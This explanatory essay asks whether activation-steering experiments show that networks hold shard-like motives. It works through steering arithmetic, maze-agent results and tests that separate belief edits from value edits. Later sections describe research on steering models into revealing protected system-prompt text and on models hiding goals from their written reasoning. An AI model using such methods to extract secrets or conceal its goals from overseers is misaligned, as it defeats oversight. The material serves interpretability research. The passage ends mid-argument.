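# Does activation steering show that neural networks have shard-like motives?

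## What activation steering and shards are

Activation steering changes a neural network's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs, without retraining it. Shard theory is a research programme about the values that trained agents end up with. It holds that training produces many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each of which becomes active in particular situations. Alex Turner, who started shard theory with Quintin Pope, also led some of the early steering experiments, and shard theorists soon read the results as evidence for the theory. Whether they were right depends on what a steering experiment does to a network and on what a shard is supposed to be, which is less clear.

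### Activations, weights and the residual stream

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they vary with the input. Activation steering, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the weights.

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) passing through a stack of layers. Every token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describe the stream as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. Leaving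 out a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where a_ℓ comes from the layer's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and m_ℓ from its multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. Everything enters by addition. So if an experimenter adds some numbers of their own halfway up the stack, the later layers process them just as they would process numbers that an earlier layer had written.

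Shard theory was first concerned with a different kind of network, the policy network, which turns observations into action probabilities. For an agent that navigates mazes, the observation might be a picture of the maze and the output a probability for each possible move. Engineers train policy networks by reinforcement learning. The network acts and sometimes receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. Policy networks also have activations at every layer, so the same kind of intervention works on them.

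Steering also relies on the assumption that some directions in a layer's activation space represent recognisable concepts, such as anger or the French language. This space has one dimension for each activation, so a layer with 1,600 activations per token, as in the language model GPT-2-XL, has a space of 1,600 dimensions, and each possible state is a point in it. Researchers call the assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues find good support for the claim that some concepts correspond to directions, but many counterexamples to the claim that all of them do.

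### Steering step by step

The simplest recipe needs only a pair of short prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, used "Love" and "Hate" among others. They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the activations at a chosen layer, h₊ for the first prompt and h₋ for the second. The steering vector is the difference:

v = h₊ − h₋

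Subtracting cancels much of what the two runs have in common (both prompts are a single English word at the start of a text) and leaves what sets them apart. The experimenter then runs the model on the text to be steered, as far as the same layer, where the activations are h. There they become

h′ = h + c·v

and the remaining layers finish the run as usual. The number c is the steering strength. A positive c pushes towards "Love", a negative one towards "Hate", and zero changes nothing.

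With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, a model continued the words "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A "wedding" vector made the model talk about weddings. The experimenter has to choose the vector's strength and the layer and token positions where it is added. These choices affect the results, and Turner and colleagues found that the middle layers worked best. Other researchers average over many contrasting pairs of prompts, which makes the vector less dependent on the quirks of any one pair.

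Two activations are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a tiny model has activations (5, 1) on "Love" and (1, 4) on "Hate", so that v = (4, −3). An unfriendly prompt gives h = (1, 3). Suppose also that the rest of the network does something very simple: it subtracts the second number from the first and treats the result as the log-odds of a kind continuation over an unkind one, that is, the logarithm of the one probability divided by the other. Without steering the log-odds are 1 − 3 = −2, which makes the probability of a kind continuation about 12%. With c = 0.5,

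h′ = (1, 3) + 0.5 × (4, −3) = (3, 1.5)

and the log-odds rise to 1.5, or about 82%. With c = −0.5 the activations become (−1, 4.5) and the probability drops below 1%. No weight has changed in any of this. The same fixed subtraction has received different numbers. (In a real network the later layers are far from linear, and nothing guarantees that doubling c doubles the effect.)

### Adding, clamping and deleting

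People use "steering" loosely for several interventions that test different things. One of these, clamping, means holding an activation, or the activity along a direction, at a chosen value whatever the input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet as a weighted sum of "feature" directions, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token. They then fixed the activity of one feature and let the run continue. If the feature's activity was f, clamping it to k amounts to adding (k − f) times the feature's direction, so the size of the addition depends on how active the feature already was.

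Deleting a direction, or directional ablation, takes away whatever part of the activations lies along it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the formula as

x − r rᵀx

where x is the list of activations and r is the direction, scaled to length one. The product rᵀx measures how much of x lies along r, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Deletion needs no steering strength, and *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark that covers both methods, accordingly uses a coefficient for addition and none for deletion.

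These behave differently in the toy model. The table gives the activations and the probability of a kind continuation for the unfriendly prompt and for a friendly prompt that starts at (4, 1).

| Intervention | Unfriendly prompt | Friendly prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3), 12% | (4, 1), 95% |
| Add 0.5·v | (3, 1.5), 82% | (6, −0.5), over 99% |
| Clamp the first number to 5 | (5, 3), 88% | (5, 1), 98% |
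| Delete the direction of v | (1.8, 2.4), 35% | (1.92, 2.56), 35% |

Addition shifts the activations for both prompts by the same amount, so the difference between them is preserved. Clamping overwrites whatever information the first number held about the prompt. Deletion leaves the two prompts' activations almost alike, because they differed almost entirely along v. Roughly, addition and clamping test whether a direction can drive a behaviour, and deletion tests whether the network was already relying on that direction.

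### Shard theory

Udell (2022) gave the theory's first general statement in *Shard Theory*, using the example of a baby. The baby's neocortex begins with more or less random computations, alongside hardwired circuitry that responds to sugar. When a lollipop ends up on the baby's tongue, this circuitry fires and strengthens whatever computations were just active, perhaps including one that moves a hand towards a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. That computation is then more likely to run the next time a red disk comes into view, and it grows stronger if sugar follows again. If crying happens to bring lollipops within reach, the computation behind crying also grows stronger and becomes linked to the one behind reaching. Udell uses the term "shard" for a context-activated computation that steers behaviour, and argues that reinforcement learning builds shards in artificial networks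 as well.

On this account, reward leaves the agent with many shards, rather than a desire for reward itself. Each shard is an influence on decisions, tied to something that went along with reward in the agent's past. The simplest are little more than a trigger and a rote sequence of movements. Udell also describes sophisticated shards that have rich models of the world and bargain with one another over what the agent does. Someone who swings between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars would have an alcohol shard that takes over when drink is in sight, and other shards that keep drink out of sight when they can. Udell is less confident in the theory's predictions about language models than in those about reinforcement learners, and thinks the whole attempt will probably fail.

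In the weak sense, a shard is any computation that switches on in some contexts and influences decisions. In the strong sense, it must also pursue or value something in particular and be one of several shards in the agent. A reflex that turns a maze agent left at every blue wall is a shard only in the weak sense. The drinker's alcohol shard, if it exists, is a shard in the strong sense.

An early objection to the weak sense was that one can divide almost any policy into pieces. Suppose a robot's only goal is to reach its charging station, and it finds the shortest path with a single search procedure. An observer can still describe it as having one piece that turns it left when the station is to the left, another that backs it out of dead ends, and a third that slows it near the dock. Each piece switches on in some contexts and influences decisions, even though the robot was built with only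 one goal. If even this robot has shards, then finding shards in a network doesn't count against the theory's rivals, including the view that an agent maximises a single utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes).

The strong sense doesn't apply to the robot, which has only one goal, or to a bundle of reflexes, none of which pursues anything. For a baby with a juice shard and a candy shard, it implies that the two favour different outcomes, that each has more influence in some situations than in others, and presumably that the juice shard still favours getting juice when somebody blocks the usual route to it. These claims could be wrong, and they are the ones worth testing, but they are hard to test. At the end of 2022, shard theory still had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for identifying one in a network, which is probably part of why steering looked so promising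 to the theory's proponents.

### Two readings of a successful experiment

Suppose experimenters subtract a "cheese vector" from a maze agent's activations, and the agent then largely ignores the cheese. On the motive reading, the intervention has weakened a motivational component, a part of the network that sets which outcomes it favours rather than what it represents as true. On the concept reading, the intervention has changed a concept representation, a pattern of activations that encodes some property of the input, the text or the situation, and the rest of the network has responded to the altered information as it normally would. Similarly, a person may walk past the fridge because they have lost their appetite or because they think it is empty, and an observer couldn't tell which from that behaviour alone.

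The first number in the toy model could measure goodwill towards the person addressed, or it could encode that this is the kind of text in which people write affectionately. The sums and the steered text are the same either way. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that the existence of a deception feature doesn't show whether a model only knows about lies, is capable of lying, or is actually lying.

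Showing that a network represents something, such as cheese, is only weak evidence that it has a shard for it. Udell points out that a shard must have feature detectors for whatever activates it, so shard theory predicts that a network with a cheese shard will have a cheese detector. But any other account would also predict a cheese detector in an agent that can find cheese.

What matters is how the two readings differ in what they lead one to expect. A result favours one reading only so far as the other would have made it less likely. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

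odds after the result = odds before × P(result, given the motive reading) / P(result, given the concept reading)

Suppose that a plain steering success has a 90% chance of occurring if the vector acts on a motive, and also a 90% chance if it acts on a concept. The ratio of these chances is 1, so the success doesn't change the odds, however striking the demonstration is. A result with a 60% chance on the motive reading and a 20% chance on the concept reading would triple the odds of a motive, from even to three to one. These numbers are invented, and in practice people can only argue about which reading a result favors and whether it favors it strongly.

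Successful steering alone is still evidence against the idea that the direction has no bearing on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues likewise treat it as evidence of causal influence that does not by itself explain the mechanism. The added vector may change several features at once, or produce the behaviour through a process that the network doesn't normally use. In that case, neither reading would describe how the unsteered network makes its decisions.

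Both readings can be right. A vector made by subtracting one run's activations from another's may change both what the network represents and what it favours. Even where the motive reading is right, it is a weaker claim than shard theory in the strong sense. An agent with a single goal that is always active also has a motivational component, and researchers could presumably find a vector that weakens it. Showing that an agent has shards requires further evidence that it has several such components and that the situation determines which of them is active.

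## The case that steering reveals learned motives

Shard theory led Turner's team to expect that steering would change what an agent pursues, before there was much evidence that it could. Their case that steering reveals learned motives rests on an argument that agents with shards should be steerable, and on forecasts they wrote down in advance.

### Why context-dependent goals should be steerable

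It isn't obvious that steering, which leaves an agent's weights alone, should change its goals. Julian Schulz, whom Turner's team thanked for help with its work on GPT-2-XL, explained why shard theorists expected it anyway. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A network's weights hold its general way of behaving, and its activations hold information about the situation it is in now.
2. A trained agent has no single overarching goal. It has several values, each of which becomes active in particular situations.
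3. So which goal the agent is pursuing at the moment is a fact about its present situation.
4. So the network carries that fact in its activations.
5. So someone who changes the activations can change which goal the agent pursues.

Schulz added that it might be harder to steer an agent towards a goal for which it has no shard.

Step 2 is shard theory itself. Step 4 is safe for a network without memory, such as the maze agent, because only its activations can change from one input to the next. Step 5 is riskier, because the information could be so tangled with everything else that no single added vector changes it without changing other things too.

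The argument therefore infers steerability from shard theory. Using steering as evidence for shard theory reverses that inference, which works only to the extent that an agent without shards would be harder to steer. A single-goal agent can also be steered, because changing its information about where things are will make it go somewhere else. But a vector shouldn't be able to switch it to a different goal while leaving its picture of its surroundings intact. Schulz's argument needs evidence of a vector that does this.

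*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some later evidence for step 2 in language models. It examines neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that are linked to values the model expresses without being told to. The neurons for achievement tend to respond to text about personal projects, effort and overcoming setbacks, even when the text never mentions achievement as a value. This is the right kind of sensitivity to context. But a neuron that responds to stories about setbacks may only be detecting a topic, and an automated method produced the descriptions of what each neuron responds to.

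### Turner's three conditions

Turner was more specific about what steering a motive would require. Taking helpfulness as the example, he gave three conditions that he thought would together be sufficient:

1. The network's weights contain circuitry for being helpful.
2. There is a direction in activation space such that adding it engages this circuitry more strongly, without much damage to the network's other abilities.
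3. There is a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction.

Turner thought the second condition was probably true if shard theory describes trained networks correctly, and the third probable given the second. The hard part would be knowing which pair of inputs to use. The first condition also limits the method, since steering can only engage what training has already built. He therefore didn't expect steering to replace training altogether.

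Suppose an experimenter picks a pair of prompts, adds the difference between their activations, and gets more helpful answers that are still fluent and accurate. This is good evidence that some direction increases helpful output with little harm to other abilities, which is part of the second condition. It also suggests that the chosen pair differs along such a direction, as the third condition requires. But the first two conditions assume that the circuitry this direction engages is motivational, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption. The same conditions would account for the wedding vector in GPT-2-XL, which nobody takes as evidence that the model wanted to get married, if "circuitry for being helpful" were replaced with "circuitry for writing about weddings".

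A failure to steer would also be weak evidence, because the experimenter may have chosen the wrong pair. Turner suggested examining all of a vector's effects on behaviour and decomposing the vector with interpretability tools, rather than only checking whether the intended effect appeared.

### What shard theory implied for the maze agent

The team first studied a policy network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and the network earned a reward only by reaching it. After training, the team put the cheese anywhere in the maze.

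One reader of Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, couldn't see what the study had to do with shard theory. Turner answered with a list of claims that he had drawn from the theory:

- Agents have several goals, which become active in different contexts.
- An agent's history of reward predicts which goal a situation activates. (Cheese near the top right corner, for instance, should have more pull than cheese elsewhere.)
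- Each goal consists of smaller circuits, or "subshards", which experimenters can adjust separately.
- The pattern of rewards in training predicts which goals the agent will form in the first place.

Turner wrote that the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. He also said he hadn't yet carefully worked out how much of the credit shard theory deserved.

According to a further comment on the study, the agent should always go to the cheese if reward took strict priority in shaping it, because going to the corner often earns nothing in training. But the trained agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Going to the top right isn't a goal that maximises reward in training, since an agent that arrives there still has to find the cheese. The commenter concluded that the network had learned several goals, which vary in strength with the situation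 and don't each maximise reward.

I think this is the best part of the proponents' case because it addresses whether the network has several goals and whether context decides between them, which a single steering success can't do.

This argument matters only if somebody holds the opposing view, though, and another reader doubted that anyone believes reward takes priority in this strict way. A single fixed rule that weighs distance to the cheese against distance to the corner could presumably produce the same mix of behaviour.

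Shard theory also suggested a more unusual prediction, that the agent's choices would depend on the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps needed to reach it. If the agent simply discounted distant rewards, only the number of steps should matter. Turner expected straight-line distance to matter too, because cheese that looks close resembles the situations in which the agent used to earn rewards. This was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began, and the first analysis supported his prediction. On a second set of 10,000 runs, however, straight-line distance failed to predict the agent's choices in some of the regressions. The team also expected the agent to choose the cheese less often when the agent was further from the top right block at the point of decision. They found the opposite effect, which they later attributed to a statistical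 artefact.

### The value-editing conjecture

Before releasing any results, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, asked readers of *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* to divide their probability between three descriptions of the maze agent: it plans towards a single objective, it has several contextually activated goals, or it has something weirder than both. One reader answered 10%, 60% and 30%. Another gave 0.5% to the single objective and 99% to something weirder, and wrote that the probability of several goals depended on the definition. These are only two volunteers, but both already thought a single objective was unlikely, so evidence against it couldn't have moved them far towards shard theory.

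The second reader also gave about a 12% chance that one could edit what the agent is trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The edit had to be less trivial than changing where the agent perceives the cheese.

The team's boldest forecast, the "algebraic value-editing conjecture", was that simple methods can deeply modify a range of a model's alignment-relevant properties without retraining. One example is adding a "niceness vector" made from nice and not-nice prompts. Turner recorded his confidence in three versions of the idea and revised it twice.

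| Forecast | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It does at least as well as an earlier, more elaborate edit of a game-playing network | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The first and third numbers fell when several other vectors failed in the maze, then rose again after new results. The original 60% for language models is from January 2023, when Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes.

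A colleague then objected that if the conjecture were right, the maze agent should have more than one working vector. Turner gave his first idea for a "top-right vector" a 30% chance of working, and it worked. He also put an 80% chance on the cheese vector working on at least seven of fourteen related networks. It worked on nearly all of them; the exceptions were one that never went out of its way for cheese and one with an ambiguous result. Both tests could have failed, so their success supports the claim that the method is general. They are weaker evidence about what the vectors change, because much of the surprise was that an agent still behaved sensibly after activations from one run were added to another. That is equally surprising on the motive reading and the concept reading.

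The wording of the third forecast also changed. When Turner repeated it at the end of March, edited for clarity, it referred to a language model's "decision-making influences", such as a tendency to be nice, instead of its "values". This version is easier to satisfy because many things besides values influence decisions, including a belief about where the cheese is.

Turner illustrated the conjecture with a thought experiment. Researchers record a person's brain activity while the person watches television and smells a donut, then subtract the activity from the same evening without the donut. When they add the difference to the person's brain activity at work, the person wants donuts. But the two evenings differ in what the person smells, so the addition might make them smell a donut at work and want one for that reason. Turner's second example, of two brain states that differ mainly in how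 much someone feels like being nice, illustrates editing a motive much better. The cheese vector is like the donut example because it comes from comparing the same maze with and without cheese.

In a footnote he explained that by "wants X" he meant that something "contextually influences the policy to steer towards X". In that sense the donut vector does make the person want donuts, and so would a convincing smell of donuts. This definition is close to the weak sense of "shard".

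In 2024, Turner judged that the conjecture seemed true and called it his most successful prediction. Steering has worked widely in language models. But the conjecture is about what experimenters can do to a model's properties, so it could be true of networks that have no shards.

The GPT-2-XL write-up of May 2023 used the name "activation additions" instead of "algebraic value editing", which implies that the experimenter edits values. The team later described the new name as replacing a more "theory-laden" one. It still suspected that the method could adjust the goals a network pursues, but it urged readers to stay uncertain about how steering vectors work.

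### The secret-keeping test

Tristan Hume suggested an experiment to test whether steering can change the weight of a language model's values. As Turner recalled it, the experimenter tells a capable model never to repeat a secret, such as "I hate dogs", unless the user gives the password "abcde", and checks that the model complies. The experimenter then finds an "I can't keep secrets" vector, adds it, and checks whether the model reveals its secrets in a range of situations. Nobody had done the experiment by May 2023, when Turner estimated a 65% chance that a competent team could make it work within eight months.

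Nobody appears to have published the test in this form. The forecast was about what a competent team could do, so the lack of a published result leaves it unresolved.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the nearest result in *The Model's Tell*, a study of attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. They compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on attacks that got it to reproduce at least half of the protected text with its activations on attacks that didn't. Adding the difference generally increased the amount of text the model revealed, and subtracting it generally reduced the amount. The experiment had no password, and the vector came from successful and failed attacks, which may differ in how they word the request. Hume's test also starts with a model that won't reveal its secret, whereas this model's replies to attacks already reproduced about half of the protected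 text on average without steering.

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer in how it builds its vectors. It uses pairs of prompts that give MiniMax-M2.5 the same goal, but one prompt in each pair also tells the model to hide that goal from its written reasoning. One vector came from cosmetic goals and the other from malicious ones, yet the two were similar and had nearly identical effects. So the direction seems to concern hiding in general, which is what Hume's test would need. But it could still encode that the model has been told to hide something, rather than any tendency to obey.

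Even a clean success would leave room for other explanations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One of the most effective ways to elicit it was to begin the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. They also tried filling the prompt with dialogues in which an assistant announces that it can't keep secrets and then reveals one, which is almost a text version of Hume's vector. To look inside the models, they read the activations but did not steer them. A steering vector might work like the opening words, by making the text resemble a confession already under way.

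Steering might also work by disrupting a behaviour without changing the motive behind it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that steering increased honesty in models that withhold censored facts. The study also tested adding random noise to the activations, because noise could disrupt a model's refusals or dishonesty. If noise alone made a model reveal a censored fact, there would be little reason to think that a steering vector had changed a motive.

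### Motives made of parts that are not motives

Proponents gave their general answer to objections of this kind when discussing the maze agent. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 grids of activations, called channels. High values in channel 55 mark the position of the cheese, and raising a single activation in that channel often draws the agent to another part of the maze. A reader asked why the team called this channel part of the agent's cheese-seeking motivation, when it could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is.

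The team replied that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location counts as retargeting its motivation. "Cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the agent towards a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. Every motivation must eventually reduce to operations that are not motivational, so anyone examining one of these operations will be tempted to ask where the motivation really is, and whether "this channel [is] just noting where the cheese is".

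A motive can be made of parts that are not themselves motives. No neuron in a hungry person's brain is hungry, and if every motive had to contain another motive, there would be no motives. So it would be a mistake to reject the motive reading just because channel 55 looks like ordinary machinery.

But the parts of a machine can do different jobs. A thermostat heats a room whenever s − r is greater than zero, where s is the temperature set on the dial and r is the reading from its sensor. With the dial at 20 degrees, the room settles at 20. It settles at 15 instead if someone turns the dial down by 5, or if they leave the dial alone and put a small heater by the sensor that makes every reading 5 degrees too high. Although the dial and the sensor are both metal and wire, the dial sets the temperature the thermostat brings about, while the sensor registers the current temperature.

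The reply doesn't draw this distinction. Its definition includes both the dial and the sensor in the thermostat's "warmth-seeking motivation", and it likewise includes the pixels that show the cheese in the maze agent's motivation. The word can be used that way, but then finding part of a motivation doesn't show that anyone has found what sets the agent's goals. The reader who had raised the question accepted the reduction and made a similar point, reserving "values" for parts that would let someone control a capable agent reliably. The team agreed that editing beliefs wouldn't give that control, and said it was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

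According to another reply in the discussion, several channels track the cheese and seem to start computations that encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. This pattern fits the idea of subshards better than channel 55 alone does, but it also fits a single goal with several sensors, much as one thermostat can take readings from two rooms.

The room's temperature can't reveal whether someone has tampered with the dial or the sensor, because the heating depends only on s − r. A display connected to the sensor can, since it shows 15 after someone turns down the dial and 20 when the heater is distorting the sensor's reading. Information about the world usually serves more than one purpose, so corrupting it should disturb other behaviour that relies on it, while changing a goal should not. Such behaviour is hard to find in the maze agent, which does little except move, but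 a language model can also answer questions. In Hume's test, an experimenter could ask the steered model whether anyone has given the password. If it correctly answers no but still reveals the secret, it probably hasn't just mistaken its situation for one in which it may do so.

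## The case that steering reveals only controllable concepts

A sceptic can accept every steering demonstration as genuine and still see no reason to talk about motives, because editing any number that later layers use to compute the output changes the output. This holds whether the number encodes how much the agent favours cheese, where the cheese is, which language a text is in, or who is speaking.

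Neuroscientists have steered monkeys' choices in a similar way, by passing electric current through their brains. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews experiments in which a monkey watches moving dots, looks towards one of two targets to report their direction, and receives a drink if it is right. In one area of the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons fire most for the same direction of motion. Passing 10 microamps through a cluster of these neurons made the monkeys report that direction more often, whether the dots were easy or hard to judge. Moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre removed the bias, and raising the current to 80 microamps made performance generally worse instead of biasing it. The monkeys wanted the drink throughout, and the current presumably changed what they saw rather than making them want the dots to move in a particular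 direction.

The sceptic can accept that some representations don't affect behaviour. Cicmil and Krug discuss some neurons that respond to both visual and balance signals about which way an animal is heading, but stimulating them biased the animal's judgements only in the visual task. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the similar point that a direction in a language model can encode a variable without governing the model's choices, so reading a variable and steering it together make a stronger test than either alone. This combined test rules out representations that don't affect behaviour, but a belief can pass it as well as a motive.

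### One choice, two edits

Suppose a maze agent reaches a fork where one path leads to a spot at the north end that may hold cheese. Its log-odds of taking the cheese path are

w·p − 1

where w is how much it values cheese, p is how likely it thinks cheese is there, and 1 is the pull of the other path. With w = 4 and p = 0.9, the log-odds are 2.6 and the probability of taking the cheese path is 0.93.

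An experimenter now adds a vector and the probability falls to 0.50. The vector could have lowered p to 0.25, since 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0, or lowered w to 1.11, since 1.11 × 0.9 − 1 is also about 0. It could also have changed both, setting w to 2 and p to 0.5. The choice at this fork depends only on the product of w and p, so it doesn't reveal which of them changed.

Economists call this an identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from choices. It reports that in both fields, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A standard model in both makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/σ), where Q is the action's value to the agent, including its expected consequences, and σ sets how much unobserved influences affect the choice.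 For two actions, the log-odds of choosing one over the other equal the difference in their values divided by σ. The maze example is this model with the cheese path worth w·p, the other path worth 1, and σ equal to 1.

Observing more than one choice helps distinguish an edit to the agent's beliefs from an edit to its values. Suppose a similar fork leads to a spot at the south end, where the agent puts the chance of cheese at 0.5. It normally takes that path with probability 0.73. Editing its belief about the north end leaves this probability at 0.73, but editing the value it places on cheese lowers it to 0.39. The experimenter can also ask the agent whether cheese is at the north end. The answer serves the same purpose as the thermostat's display, because the belief edit changes it and the value edit does not.

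A vector could do other things as well, and the table compares them.

| What the vector changes | Takes cheese path, north | Takes cheese path, south | Reported chance of cheese, north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Belief about the north end only | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Value of cheese everywhere | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Belief about cheese everywhere (every p × 0.28) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
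| Value of cheese at the north end only | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| A fixed penalty of 2.6 on these paths | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The report separates a change in belief from a change in value, but the south end alone doesn't, because a vector that makes cheese seem less likely everywhere has the same effect there as one that makes the agent value cheese less. The value edit confined to the north end matters for shard theory in particular, since a shard's influence is supposed to depend on the situation. A vector that works only in some places may have changed either a local belief or a value that is active only there.

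The fixed penalty is a bias against certain paths, whatever is at the end of them. Replacing the cheese with something else the agent wants would distinguish this penalty from a lower value for cheese, because only the penalty would still deter the agent from taking those paths.

Researchers who study animal learning use comparable tests. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* sets out procedures for changing the two separately. In one, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then food arrives whether it presses or not. The animal presses less because pressing no longer makes a difference. In the other, the animal learns to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain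 for another, and then eats its fill of one reward. If it cuts back mainly on the action that had earned that reward, the action depended on the reward's value to the animal. A habit would persist in both cases, at least for a while.

Beliefs should also respond to evidence in a way that values don't. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, distinguish states that track what is probable, which ought to change to fit the world, from states that track what is valuable, which the agent satisfies by changing the world. The belief edit in the example cut the odds of cheese at the north end from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 3, a factor of 27. New evidence that favours cheese by 27 to 1 would restore p to 0.9 and the choice to 0.93. After the value edit, even certainty that the cheese is there would raise the choice only from 0.50 to 0.53. (This works only if the experimenter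 adds to the belief. If they clamp it, no evidence can move it.)

### What to look for in a steering experiment

These comparisons give five tests:

1. **Other uses of the information.** After steering, does the network still answer questions and do other tasks correctly when they depend on the same facts? If so, a changed belief is less likely.
2. **The same outcome by other means.** Does the effect carry over to new places, and to routes that require different actions?
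3. **Other outcomes by the same means.** Does the agent still take the same route to get something else?
4. **New evidence.** Does strong evidence about the facts undo the effect?
5. **Several values.** Can experimenters change one value and leave another intact, and does the situation determine which of them matters? Only the strong sense of "shard" requires this.

None of the tests is decisive. A language model's report is a form of behaviour, so steering might change what the model says about the cheese without changing the information it holds. A task that needs the information for some other purpose is therefore a better test than a direct question. Decoding the right location from the steered activations isn't enough either, because the network may hold several copies of the information, and its choice may depend on the one that the vector corrupted.

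A deeper problem is that all the tests assume something about how an agent turns beliefs and values into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assumptions about the agent's planning, and that observing a suboptimal agent across many tasks may not help. An agent that dislikes cheese, dislikes the other path a quarter as much, and reliably chooses whatever it likes less could behave exactly like the cheese-lover at every fork. Researchers can learn more from steering than from observation because they can edit the agent's parts, but calling one part "the value" still depends on an assumed rule for how the parts combine. The rule assumed in the maze example is reasonable for a simple agent but riskier for a large language model.

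*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests that beliefs and desires can be told apart statistically, because a belief will share a lot of information with the agent's past observations, whereas a desire will be independent of them but share a lot of information with the agent's actions. This test suits an agent whose desires are constant. But a shard that becomes active near cheese depends on what the agent observes, so its activity would look partly like a belief. In a policy network without memory, every activation that varies does so with the input. Dependence on observations therefore can't settle whether an activation represents a motive, and both sceptics and shard theorists have to look at how it affects later choices.

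### Controlling a capable planner

In the discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the reader who had questioned the team's description of channel 55 argued that whether a vector edits beliefs or values matters in practice, even if both kinds of edit can produce the same behaviour. He didn't expect belief edits to give "scalable" control, because once an agent is smart enough and its plans are complicated enough, there is no reliable way to get from a state of its world model to a broad kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket or petting every cat in the environment.

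In the maze, a false belief about where the cheese is works well for steering the agent because the agent does little except walk to places. But suppose someone wants a household robot to put the red balls in the blue basket, and the robot wants a tidy room. That person would need to give the robot a false belief that the basket is the tidiest place for the balls. The robot might still throw the balls away, or check the basket and find out that the belief was false. If the robot wanted a quiet room instead, the person would need to give it a different false belief.

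The maze formula shows the same problem on a small scale. Changing p by Δp changes the log-odds by w·Δp, so the effect depends on what the agent values and reverses if the agent avoids cheese. Changing w by Δw changes the log-odds by p·Δw. Because p is never negative, someone who raises the value of cheese knows which way the edit will push without knowing what the agent believes. A capable planner would also use its own knowledge and skill to pursue the new goal, and find ways round obstacles that the experimenter hadn't thought of.

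The reader's classic example of a part that would allow this kind of control was a utility function, though he said agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one. Turner agreed about beliefs, and said he didn't think giving a general AI's internal search a new target was a very practical way to control it. He cared more about the structure of learned motivations, because studying it might show which goals training tends to produce and how to arrange training to get better ones. He was also interested in the new interpretability and steering techniques this research might produce.

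This answer is consistent, but if belief edits would not control a capable planner, then redirecting a maze agent is little evidence that similar edits would control one, unless they act on something other than beliefs. A failure of scalable control still wouldn't refute shard theory. If a shard is active only in some situations and competes with other shards when it is, even perfect edits to it would give only partial control. The reader's standard is therefore stricter than the one shard theory has to meet.

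### Steering as a change in prior belief

So far the sceptic has argued only that steering *could* work without touching a motive. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of what it does in language models. They suppose that a model has learned "latent concepts", unstated properties of a situation that help it predict the text. One such concept, c, might be that the assistant in this conversation has a psychopathic personality, and c′ is its absence. Given a prompt x, Bayes' rule in logarithms says

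log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

The first term on the right is the log-odds of the concept before the prompt (the prior), and the second is the evidence from the prompt. According to Bigelow and colleagues, examples in a prompt add to the evidence, while steering shifts the prior.

Their main experiments asked chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a given statement was something they would say, with "Yes" or "No" as the possible answers. Before the question, the prompt could include up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant had answered as the persona would. The researchers varied the number of these exchanges and the steering strength. The argument that steering shifts a prior goes as follows:

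1. Assume that the activations are a sum of concept directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, each weighted by how far its concept is present.
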